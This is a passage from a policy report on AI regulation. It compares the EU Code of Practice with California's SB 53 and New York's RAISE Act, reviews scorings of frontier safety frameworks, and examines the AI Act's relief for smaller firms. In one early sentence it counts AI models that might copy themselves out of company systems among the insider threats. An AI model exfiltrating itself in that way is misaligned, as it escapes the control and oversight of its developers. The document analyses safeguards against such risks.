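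The chapter treats theft as a separate problem because a thief who copies a model's parameters can run it without any of the developer's filters. The developer defines which attackers it intends to keep out. These must include outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, as well as insiders, which under the Code include AI models that might copy themselves out of the company's systems. The required measures include a register of every stored copy of the parameters, strong encryption, background checks and limits on who has access. A model is exempt from this commitment if it is less capable than one that anyone can download.

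Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to or safer than one that has already been through the process. If the developer searches early and can't find anyone qualified, it may go ahead without outside testing, but it must count the missing tests as a source of uncertainty when it judges the risk. After release, it must give an adequate number of outside researchers free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards. It may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

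The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm. The developer has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. It sends updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, then submits a final report within 60 days.

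The last category could in principle include discrimination by the recruitment agency's CV tool, if the underlying model contributed to it. The developer would first have to hear about the discrimination. The Code expects the developer to tell other firms about its reporting channels and to watch sources such as press reports and incident databases.

### The duties in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address some of the same topics in much less detail. Both rely mainly on publication, and the state can penalise a large frontier developer for not following its published framework. California's definition of catastrophic risk is narrower than the Code's list. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, so harmful bias in hiring would not count.

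| | EU Code of Practice | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Full text to the AI Office; public summary where needed | Large developers publish it and follow it | Large developers publish it and follow it |
| Dangerous capabilities | Four named risks; measurable tiers; no release if the risk is unacceptable | Developer describes its own thresholds and safeguards | Close to California's |
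| Outside assessment | Required, with two exceptions | Developer describes how it uses third parties | Close to California's |
| First report of an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

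California's SB 53 holds a developer to its own framework but doesn't forbid the release of a dangerous model, so a company that makes few commitments has few it could violate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) adds that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. It is hard to see how a company could break a commitment such as "we may consider delaying release". The law does go further than a product rule would, because the framework must also cover models that a company uses only internally.

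SB 53 also links these duties to general standards. A large developer's framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. The statute names no particular standard and sets no minimum, so a developer could write only that it holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and consults the NIST framework. A more useful description would explain which parts of a standard shaped which decisions, for example that the company follows ISO's risk standards in estimating severity and likelihood separately. Readers could then compare that claim with the company's reports on its models.

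### Company frameworks and ISO's risk standards

*Safety Frameworks and Standards*, a memo published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in October 2025, examines how much general standards could add to the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. Ziosi and colleagues compared these frameworks with ISO 31000 and three other documents on risk, ISO/IEC 23894, ISO/IEC Guide 51 and ISO 14971. ISO/IEC 23894 applies ISO 31000 to AI and, according to *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), covers activities from consultation and risk assessment to monitoring and reporting. ISO/IEC Guide 51 is for committees that write safety into other standards, and ISO 14971 is for makers of medical devices.

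The memo excludes ISO/IEC 42001 and other management system standards because risk management is only part of what they cover. Its conclusions therefore don't show whether the certificates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft hold make up for any weaknesses in their frameworks.

Frontier developers' frameworks contain several things that the general standards lack. They set capability thresholds for specific dangers. Some, such as Anthropic's and Microsoft's, start with a quick assessment and run deeper tests only if it finds warning signs, which saves effort when there are many dangers to check. The frameworks also describe safeguards specific to frontier models, such as misuse filters and staged release. Some include channels for reporting serious incidents, which ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 do not explicitly address. The standards also rarely mention third-party testing, which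 Ziosi and colleagues consider crucial for frontier AI.

The standards also start from a product's intended purpose and setting. This works well for the CV tool but not for a general-purpose model, whose uses the developer can't list in advance. Revising the standards also takes time. ISO reviews its standards every five years, while the interval for IEC standards can range from three to twelve years. ISO/IEC 23894 dates from 2023, so its first review would fall in 2028 on ISO's timetable.

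The frameworks are weaker on basic reasoning about risk, and most don't define the term. OpenAI refers to "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to some baseline, and Microsoft's wording implies the same idea. The choice of baseline can change the result completely. If the baseline includes a competitor's released model that already helps attackers, a second model with the same ability has little marginal risk, even though attackers could do serious damage with either.

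Companies also don't usually explain why they set a threshold where they did. Anthropic, which is among the most explicit, says it loosely modelled its safety levels on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological material. It is also unclear whether "high" means the same thing for different dangers. A company that labels its model "high" for both cyberattacks and biological weapons might be describing a likely harm of moderate size in one case and an unlikely catastrophe in the other.

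Aviation has a threshold tied to risk. Aircraft designers have to keep catastrophic failures below one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. A comparable limit for a frontier developer might be a yearly chance of less than one in 10,000 that its model contributes to an attack that kills more than a thousand people. The developer would then have to use its test results to argue that its model meets that limit. Current frameworks tend to leave the connection between test results and real-world risk unclear, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

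Aviation has decades of accident records and frontier AI has almost none, so the one in 10,000 would be mostly guesswork. That is a good argument against a legal limit of that kind, but a weaker one against writing the estimate down, since a company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk whether or not it has named it. The Code is a sensible compromise because it requires an estimate of probability and severity but lets the developer express it in words.

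The Code already combines the two traditions in other ways too. Under ISO 14971, makers of medical devices may reuse the risk analysis of a similar device, but only after systematically examining how the differences could lead to harm. The Code sets similar conditions for letting developers do less testing on a model that resembles an earlier safe one. Marta Ziosi, the memo's lead author, was also a vice-chair in the drafting of the safety chapter, which helps explain the overlap.

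### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues, working at SaferAI, tried to measure the gap by scoring the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scored the written commitments on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (fulfilled to the highest standard), giving vague phrases such as "we may consider" less credit than firm promises. One researcher scored three of the four parts and another scored the fourth, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

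Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere, which builds models for businesses, came last with 8%. The researchers also calculated that a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best commitments of all 12 companies |
|---|---|---|
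| Governance: who decides, who challenges and who audits | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards, security and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: limits, thresholds and whether they are sufficient | 17% | 39% |

The governance row is the best evidence that general standards could help, because the missing items are ones that banks and manufacturers have had for years. Seven of the 12 companies did not mention internal audit of AI risks, and eight had no executive risk officer. ISO/IEC 42001 already requires internal audits and named responsibilities, and a frontier developer could extend them to its most dangerous models without new science.

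Even the companies' best commitments combined reach only 39% in analysis, so companies have less to copy from each other there. No company had set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round them. ISO 31000 can direct a developer to assess whether its safeguards work, but it can't specify how to measure that for a language model or what success rate would be low enough.

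Cohere's result shows that a company can apply a sound general procedure to a list of risks that omits the most serious ones. Cohere had the clearest procedure for ranking risks by likelihood and severity, which is close to what ISO's standards recommend, and it scored higher on that criterion than any other company. It still came last overall. Its framework excludes some dangers that other companies' frameworks cover, including loss of control, because Cohere considers the research on them immature.

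These scores measure documents, and the researchers acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it writes down. For example, xAI had promised to share test results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. A threshold could also score well and still be far too high to prevent harm. The study assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24%.

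The scores also depend on the benchmark, which SaferAI staff had helped develop and which the researchers describe as aspirational. A company that disagreed with them about what good risk management is would score badly. Siméon Campos of SaferAI worked on the benchmark, the scoring study and the Oxford memo, so the agreement between the two studies is weaker confirmation than agreement between separate groups would be.

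A more recent assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), used a different method and was also critical. For the index, published in July, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. The other five got a D or worse. The panel also found that the top four had weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if a model approached their limits, in some cases because competitors might not do the same.

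Mistral received an F for its framework, although it has signed the Code. It told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the index penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. That fairly describes how a business might adapt a model, but it doesn't address people who download one to remove the controls. A stronger objection to part of the grade is that the index relied on public material and a company survey, which Mistral did not return. The Code lets a developer give its full framework to the AI Office and publish only a summary, or nothing, so an outsider can't tell whether such a company has a weak framework or an unpublished one.

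None of these studies measured whether companies with higher scores cause less harm. They support only the narrower conclusion that general standards could improve how frontier developers assign responsibility, explain their thresholds and check their own work. The tests and safeguards have to come from people who study the models.

### Who checks that developers keep to their duties

In Europe, the AI Office checks compliance. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and recall them since 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply. The Office can also investigate companies that have signed the Code, which states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

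These powers are strong only if the Office has people who can use them. If 15 companies each had two leading models and updated both reports twice a year, the Office would receive 60 long technical reports a year, more than one a week. When the Code came out in July 2025, its chairs called for 100 staff in the Office's AI safety unit, and for faster hiring and better pay so that it could compete with the laboratories for experts. They also wrote that nobody at the Office had the job of following developments at the frontier.

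Frontier developers have begun to admit outside assessors. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of the evaluator METR access similar to that of employees. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

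OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

This improves on what Stelling and colleagues found a year earlier, when none of the 12 frameworks promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Embedded assessors can also learn things that an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor probably would not, such as how staff reacted when a test result threatened to delay a release. But the comparison with bank examiners is limited, because a bank can't choose its examiner or negotiate what the examiner may look at, and the examiner works for an authority that can impose penalties. METR can publish a critical report, but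 it depends on others to act on it.

These assessments also lack a common method. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that standardised external audits of safety frameworks do not exist, which makes it hard to tell whether companies follow their frameworks. If METR and Apollo Research each found a company's safeguards adequate, a reader couldn't assume that they had asked the same questions.

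General standards can help with frontier duties, because certifiers have audited organisations in a uniform way for decades. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes a procedure modelled on audits under ISO 9001, the quality management standard. A developer would describe in its framework the attackers it is worried about, including their skills and resources, and reviewers would check whether the tests of each model matched that description. If the framework described a team of professionals with several months to spend, but the testers gave one person an afternoon, a reviewer could report the mismatch without having to decide how dangerous the model may be.

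### Whether a standard for frontier models is on the way

No harmonised standard for general-purpose models is in preparation. The European Commission asked for standards in ten areas, from data quality to cybersecurity. All ten concern AI systems, and the current work is aimed at high-risk ones. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission has delayed standards for models because it wants to test the Code first.

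There is good reason to wait before writing a formal standard for frontier models, because formal standards take so long to produce. The experts wrote the Code in nine months, while the first harmonised standard for AI took almost three and a half years from the Commission's request to legal effect. A committee that had started on frontier models in May 2023 would have had to guess which tests would matter in late 2026. The chairs suggested reviewing the Code about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases, which is much more often than ISO's five-year cycle.

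Waiting disadvantages developers, since only a harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity. Waiting may also leave the subject to a small group. The Code's drafters consulted companies and civil society, but standards bodies have established procedures for reaching consensus and letting national members vote.

Internationally, frontier risk management still relies mostly on general standards. In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues surveyed its open problems using a structure taken from ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, with safety elements added from Guide 51. This suggests that ISO and IEC had not finished a standard for frontier models by then. The Code's chairs hope their chapter can be a starting point for global standards, and CSET thinks it may influence what other countries expect of developers.

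Developers can use the material without waiting for a standard. METR (2025) published a free safety framework template, based mainly on the Code's safety chapter, with sample wording and blanks for the company to fill in. The laboratory of forty researchers could adapt it without hiring a compliance department, though it would still have to run the tests and choose its own thresholds.

A future standard could start with the parts that change slowly: how to justify a threshold, how to report a test so that others can repeat it, who must approve a release, and how an outside assessor gains access. The tests and safeguards themselves could stay in a code that experts revise more often. The Code already allows this division, because signatories may rely on international standards to the extent that those standards cover its provisions.

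## How European law lightens duties for smaller firms

The frontier rules apply to a handful of companies, while the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to far more, including many small ones. Suppose the software company that sells the CV tool has 20 staff and a turnover of €3 million. As the provider of a high-risk system, it has to manage risks, test and document the tool, and run a quality management system. A company with 5,000 staff would have the same duties for a rival tool.

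### Why fixed costs weigh more on small firms

Much of the cost of compliance depends on the law and the system, and hardly at all on how many people a company employs. A company has to read the requirements, write a procedure for reporting incidents and assemble the technical file whether it has ten customers or ten thousand. If this work costs €200,000, it comes to €10,000 for each of the software company's 20 employees and €40 for each of the rival's 5,000. It is also nearly 7% of the software company's turnover. If the rival has ten high-risk products that share one quality management system, it pays €20,000 per product.

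Cost per employee is a poor measure of what the money buys, though. If the CV tool ranks two million applications a year, €200,000 comes to ten cents per application. An applicant loses as much when this tool marks her down as she would if a large company had made it. The law can make compliance cheaper for small providers without harming her, as long as it reduces paperwork and not testing.

The €200,000 is close to an official estimate for one part of the work, setting up a quality management system. The *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (2021), by Andrea Renda and colleagues for the Commission, put that cost at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for upkeep. For the requirements on the AI system itself, the researchers multiplied the estimated time for each task by an hourly wage. The total was about €29,000 for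 a system worth €170,000. The largest item, almost €11,000, was for accuracy and robustness.

The Commission published much lower figures with its proposal for the Act in April 2021. It expected providers to spend €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements for a system of that value, and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. Users would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight where the system needed it. For the twelve-person recruitment agency, that would be €417 to €667 per person a year.

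These estimates depend heavily on how much of the work a careful company would do anyway. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, reported in 2021 that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system. That is roughly the top estimate for setting up a quality management system and maintaining it for a year. The study's researchers objected that many companies already have such a system and would only need to adapt it. The figures also predate the Act's final text and the standards that supply its technical detail, so they are at best a rough guide to what a provider will pay in 2027.

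In November 2025 the European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, which became the 2026 amendment. In its press release, the Commission estimated the savings from relief for smaller firms at €225 million a year or more across the whole EU, but the software company can't work out its own savings from that total.

### What the 2026 amendment gives to whom

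The amendment is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has been in force since 27 July 2026. The legislators acknowledge in its recitals that late standards and slow preparation by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

The regulation takes its size classes from two Commission recommendations. An SME has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. A small mid-cap (SMC) has outgrown that class but has fewer than 750 staff, and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. A separate EU measure agreed in 2026 uses a wider definition of SMC, which the AI Act does not cite. The legislators added SMCs on the grounds that these companies grow quickly and struggle with administration much as SMEs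 do, yet would have faced the rules for large enterprises as soon as they outgrew the SME class.

A company's ownership also affects whether it counts as an SME. If a bank moves its AI team of 30 into a subsidiary it controls, the bank's staff and turnover count towards the subsidiary's size, so the subsidiary is not an SME.

| Relief | SME | SMC | Larger company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified form for technical documentation | Yes | Yes | No |
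| Quality management in proportion to size | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the text singles out smaller firms |
| Simplified version of some quality management elements | Yes, if it has no partner or linked enterprises | No | No |
| Lower fine cap for prohibited practices | Yes | No | No |
| Lower fine cap for most other violations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Priority access to an EU-level regulatory sandbox, if the AI Office sets one up | Yes | Yes | No |
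| Later dates for high-risk rules and a softer duty on AI literacy | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a company develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision before selling it. The AI Office's sandbox would take only systems that the Office supervises, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying model. The software company rents its model, so it would normally apply to a national sandbox. Each member state must have at least one running by 2 August 2027.

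Article 11 requires a provider of a high-risk system to document all the elements in Annex IV of the Act, which cover the system's design, data, testing, risk management and monitoring. An SME or SMC may supply these elements "in a simplified manner", but only on a form that the Commission has to create. Notified bodies, the independent organisations approved to assess high-risk systems, must accept the form.

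The form could save the software company several weeks of writing. The company might describe its training data in a table of sources, dates and known gaps, instead of the chapter a larger provider would write. But the documentation must still show that the system complies, so leaving an entry blank would be as serious as omitting the chapter. The regulation sets no deadline for the form.

Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to both providers and deployers. It originally required them to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures "to support the development" of that literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Commission had proposed removing the companies' duty altogether and having governments and the Commission encourage them to train their staff instead.

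The recruitment agency therefore still has to do something. A reasonable start would be for the office manager to spend an hour showing the recruiters how the tool ranks career gaps and when to ignore the ranking. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, which should help a firm with no training department. The change is a response to complaints about the burden on smaller firms, but a company with 20,000 staff benefits from the same softer wording.

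### Effort and rigour in Article 17(2)

Article 17 lists thirteen aspects of a quality management system, from a strategy for regulatory compliance to data management, incident reporting and record-keeping. Its second paragraph requires providers to implement these in proportion to the size of their organisation, particularly if they are SMEs or SMCs, so a small provider can scale them down. But every provider, whatever its size, must respect the "degree of rigour and the level of protection required" for its systems to comply.

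The first half concerns how a company organises the work. At the software company, one engineer could handle both data management and testing, a shared spreadsheet could serve as the incident log, and the managing director could approve each release after a half-hour meeting. A company with 5,000 staff would probably need separate teams, dedicated software and a release committee, because no one person could keep track of everything. The smaller company must still cover all thirteen aspects.

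The second half of Article 17(2) does not allow a provider to be less rigorous because it is small. Suppose the tool shortlists 20% of applicants without a career gap and 10% of equally qualified applicants with one. If the company tests it on 20 CVs from each group, it can expect about four shortlisted applicants in one group and two in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 CVs from each group, it can expect about 200 and 100, a difference that chance would almost never produce. The number of CVs needed depends on the size of the bias the company wants to detect, not on how many people it employs, so a small provider that tested only 20 because of its size would be reducing rigour.

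Independent review is among the cases that are harder to classify. A reviewer who did not build the system is more likely to find its faults, but at a company with three engineers, everyone may have worked on it. The Act does not settle whether the reviewer's independence is a matter of organisation, which the company may scale down, or of rigour. A sensible authority might accept a review by an engineer from another project or by a customer's technical staff, but the software company cannot be sure of that in advance.

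Article 63 might help smaller firms with quality management. It used to let only microenterprises, the smallest class of SME, comply with some elements in a simplified way, and the amendment extends this to SMEs of every size. The Commission has to write guidelines on which elements qualify, without affecting the level of protection. A company with a partner or linked enterprise is excluded, even if the whole group is small enough to be an SME. If a family firm with 50 staff owned 30% of a software company, the software company could still use the documentation form but could not simplify its quality management under Article 63.

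Article 17(2) is the best model in the Act for a standard that has to serve organisations of very different sizes, because it lets procedures vary with size but requires the same outcome. Its weakness is that small firms are the least able to pay a lawyer to tell them which procedures they can adapt and what they must still achieve.

### Fine caps for small, medium and large firms

Article 99 of the Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has three caps, each of which combines a fixed amount with a share of worldwide annual turnover:

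- €35 million or 7% for prohibited practices
- €15 million or 3% for violating most other duties, including those for high-risk systems
- €7.5 million or 1% for giving the authorities incorrect or misleading information

The cap is the higher of the two figures for a large company and the lower for an SME. In 2026, the European Union extended the lower figure to SMCs, but only for the second and third of these caps.

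| | Prohibited practice | Violation of a high-risk duty | Misleading information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company: SME, turnover €3 million | €210,000 | €90,000 | €30,000 |
| SMC with 600 staff, turnover €120 million | €35 million | €3.6 million | €1.2 million |
| Large company, turnover €1 billion | €70 million | €30 million | €10 million |

The SMC's maximum fine for violating a high-risk duty is 3% of its turnover, the same as for an SME. For a prohibited practice, its maximum is €35 million, or 29% of its turnover, while an SME never risks more than 7%. The legislators evidently did not want to lighten the penalty for the worst conduct when they extended the relief to SMCs, though they left the SME cap as it was.

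These are maximum fines, and an authority will usually impose less. Member states must also consider the economic viability of SMEs and SMCs when they set penalties. But a low cap can make it cheaper to violate a duty than to comply with it. If a proper quality management system costs €200,000 and the maximum fine for not having one is €90,000, an owner who considers only the cost might choose to risk the fine.

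On a literal reading, a start-up with no turnover could not be fined at all for violating a high-risk duty, because its cap of three per cent of turnover would be zero. Authorities have other means, including warnings and orders to take a system off the market. For a company with one product, such an order is a far greater threat than a fine of €90,000.

### The new dates

The high-risk rules were due to apply to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026. The amendment took effect six days earlier and moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

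The Commission had proposed that the duties start once standards and other support were available, and on these dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, which companies can plan around, but the duties will begin even if most of the standards are still missing. The timing is already tight for small providers. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish its template for monitoring a system after sale. If it takes that long, the software company will have three months to fill it in.

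A transitional rule in Article 111 may matter more to some firms than the delay. If a high-risk system is on the market before the rules apply, its provider and deployers have the new duties only once its design changes significantly. According to the recitals, one unit on the market before then is enough to cover others of the same type and model. If the software company sold its first subscription in 2025 and leaves the design unchanged after December 2027, neither it nor the recruitment agency will have high-risk duties for that tool. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

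A start-up that launches a competing tool in January 2028 would have the full set of duties from its first sale. The transitional rule therefore favours companies already in the market over newcomers, which tend to be smaller. The advantage may not last, because software changes often and a retrained ranking model could well count as a significant change in design. But the rule gives established providers a reason to postpone improvements, including ones that would make their tools fairer.

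### Why the Act needed its own quality management standard

The software company might reasonably ask why it can't use ISO/IEC 42001 for all this, since the international standard predates the Act and some of its customers may already want the certificate. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 paper from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that the presumption of conformity attaches to AI systems. Standards for the Act therefore have to address the risks that a particular system poses to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

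ISO/IEC 42001 covers the organisation rather than its individual products, so a company could hold a valid certificate without any document showing that a particular product meets the Act's requirements on accuracy or human oversight.

CEN and CENELEC wrote EN 18286 to fill this gap. In the newsletter post *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, adamleonsmith calls the draft a "home-grown" European standard and explains that "quality" here means compliance. Even if recruiters like the CV tool and it rarely crashes, EN 18286 requires the software company to be able to show that the tool meets its legal requirements, and to keep doing so as the tool changes.

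For each high-risk system, Article 17 requires the provider to have procedures for choosing the conformity assessment, controlling the design, testing before and after development, managing data, and monitoring the system once customers use it. If the software company added a feature that ranked candidates for promotion, it would have to apply these procedures to that feature. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 system could keep much of it, including named responsibilities, internal audits and controlled documents, and add the procedures for individual systems.

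The Commission cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October. The European Parliament's research service also records the standard's publication that month.

EN 18286 supports a presumption of conformity with Article 17 only. A small provider like the software company can follow the standard fully and still have to prove by other means that the CV tool meets the requirements on data, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. CEN-CENELEC describes EN 18286 as one of several building blocks, with others to follow in areas including risk management, logging and cybersecurity.

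EN 18286 also applies to providers of every size. Small providers get their latitude from the law, through Article 17(2) and the future guidelines under Article 63. Suppose those guidelines let an SME keep a shorter record than the standard requires. The software company could lawfully keep the shorter record, but it would no longer meet the standard on that point and so could not rely on the presumption of conformity for it. A company that can't afford a dispute with a regulator may well do the extra work for the legal certainty.

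### Which providers may assess their own systems

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to put it through a conformity assessment to establish that it meets the Act's requirements. Who performs the assessment depends on the system, regardless of the provider's size.

For most uses in Annex III, including recruitment, the provider performs the assessment itself, with no outside review before the tool reaches its first customer. The software company checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines its technical documentation, and confirms that it designed the tool and will monitor it as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and registers it in an EU database.

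Biometric systems are the exception in Annex III. A provider of facial recognition software may assess itself only if it has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, that cover the requirements. Otherwise a notified body must do the assessment. As long as EN 18286 is the only harmonised standard, a small biometrics company would have to pay for an outside assessment, however simple its product.

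AI in a regulated product follows the assessment procedure in the law for that product. The amendment clarifies that a manufacturer doesn't need a notified body merely because its product contains a high-risk AI system. If the product law lets manufacturers that apply harmonised standards assess their own products, they can still do so, but only if they also apply standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements for the system. EN 18286 covers none of those requirements because it deals with the provider's organisation, so the self-assessment option will be of little use until the remaining standards are available.

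The rule that notified bodies must accept the simplified documentation form therefore does not help the software company, which will never deal with a notified body for its CV tool. It does help small makers of biometric systems and medical devices. They may also benefit from a provision in Article 62 under which notified bodies' fees should reflect an SME's size. The amendment did not change that article, so an SMC can submit the simplified form but has no claim to the lower fee.

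Self-assessment, which has been in the Act since 2024, is probably the largest saving for small providers. It also carries the most risk for applicants, because a provider that misunderstands the requirements will approve its own mistake. An authority may find the error only after a complaint, and rejected applicants seldom learn why the tool ranked them low, as the first section explained.

### A small company with a systemic-risk model

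The laboratory of forty researchers would be an SME if its turnover or balance sheet stayed below the limits. If it trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, it would also be the provider of a model presumed to pose systemic risk, and almost none of the relief would apply to it in that role.

Articles 11, 17 and 63 cover high-risk systems, so the short form and the proportionate quality management system do not apply to models. Article 101, which the amendment did not change, sets the fines for model providers. It caps them at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, with no exception for small companies. With a turnover of €2 million, the laboratory could be fined up to €15 million, or seven and a half years' revenue. Under the SME rule in Article 99, the cap would have been €60,000.

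A cap based on the lower figure would be worse than this seemingly harsh rule, because it would drop to zero for a laboratory with investors but no customers. The Commission must still keep any fine proportionate, so it can consider the laboratory's means without being bound by them.

The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice lets smaller signatories ask the AI Office for support with some of its requirements, and a recital of the AI Act calls for simpler ways for SMEs to meet the duties for general-purpose models. Neither provision exempts the laboratory from any test. The chapter's exceptions, such as the one for models similar to an earlier safe one, depend on the model rather than the firm's size. The laboratory would have to look for the same four dangers and defend against the same thieves as a company with thousands of staff.

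European law therefore avoids the mistake of a simple size exemption, and does better on this point than the revenue tests in California and New York. But a company of forty people may not be able to do the work, since it might need a third of its staff for evaluation and security. If the AI Office wants such companies to comply, it will have to go beyond advice and offer help such as shared test sets or access to qualified evaluators.

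### Whether the relief is too little or too much

*Making digital regulation work* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) examines the difficulties that the Act's technical standards create for providers, including start-ups, and recommends more time and more practical help. The authors have a stake in the outcome. Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association and runs a company that tests AI, and Jäck works for a policy institute linked to a venture capital firm. But the delays they were concerned about did occur, and legislators cited them when they postponed the rules.

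SMEunited, which represents crafts and small enterprises in Brussels, has also long been wary of the mid-cap class, since companies with 700 staff could then compete with firms of seven for help meant for the smallest. The amendment gives some grounds for this worry, because SMCs will share priority access to the AI Office's sandbox and the Commission has to design one documentation form for every company with up to 749 staff. A form detailed enough for a medical device maker with 600 employees may not simplify the paperwork much for a software company with 20.

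Critics who call the changes cosmetic have a fair point about the size rules. The original Act already let SMEs use a simplified form, required quality management in proportion to size and gave SMEs the lower fine cap. For the software company, the new size relief is only the simplified quality management elements, whose guidelines do not exist yet. SMCs gained considerably more. The extra sixteen months do help a company with no compliance staff, provided the missing standards arrive in time for it to use them.

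In November 2025, by contrast, more than a hundred civil society groups and unions opposed the wider package of digital reforms that included the amendment, calling the package a historic rollback of digital rights. The European Trade Union Confederation had already asked in 2022 for a separate directive on algorithms at work because it considered the AI Act too weak to protect employees.

The unions' concern is most justified about the dates. Annex III covers software used to hire, promote, dismiss and monitor workers. The Act will require employers to inform workers and their representatives before they use such a system, but that duty has also moved to December 2027. It costs employers very little and doesn't depend on any technical standard, so legislators could have kept it at August 2026 and postponed only the duties that needed standards. Data protection and discrimination law apply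 in the meantime, but they don't always require employers to tell an employee that software is scoring her.

The new relief for smaller firms is harder to describe as a loss of protection, since the text repeatedly preserves the requirements for the system itself. The danger is in how authorities apply it. Job applicants will be less protected if authorities accept a weak test because a company is small, and the software company will gain nothing if they treat the short form as suspicious and ask for the long one anyway.

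The recruitment agency benefits least from the rules for smaller firms, because most of them apply to companies that sell high-risk systems. It has a lower fine cap and a lighter duty to train its staff, but no article gives it lighter deployer duties for having only twelve people. Its main difficulty is that it can't inspect how the tool works, and letting its supplier fill in a shorter form doesn't solve that problem.

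## How duties and information pass from model developers to small deployers

The recruitment agency can't examine the data used to train its CV tool or retrain the model. If a standard required it to check that data for bias, the office manager would have to leave the answer blank or copy a sentence from the vendor's website. The AI Act assigns tasks like this to the companies that can carry them out, and requires those companies to pass on some of what they learn.

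The software company with 20 staff uses the frontier developer's model in the tool it supplies to the agency. If it redesigns the tool in 2028, the transitional rule for older systems won't apply.

| From | To | What passes | Article | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Software company | Documentation of the model | 53 | Already |
| Frontier developer | Software company | Information, access and help under a written agreement | 25(4) | From 2 December 2027 |
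| Software company | Agency | Instructions for use | 13 | From 2 December 2027 |
| Agency | Software company | Findings from monitoring, and reports of risks and incidents | 26 | From 2 December 2027 |
| Agency | Job applicants | Notice that the tool helps to decide about them | 26 | From 2 December 2027 |

### From the model developer to the software company

The frontier developer must document its model for companies that plan to build it into their own AI systems. Under *Article 53*, as posted on the European Commission's website, the documentation must give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own obligations. The agency isn't building an AI system, so it can't demand these documents and can only read the summary of training content that the developer must publish.

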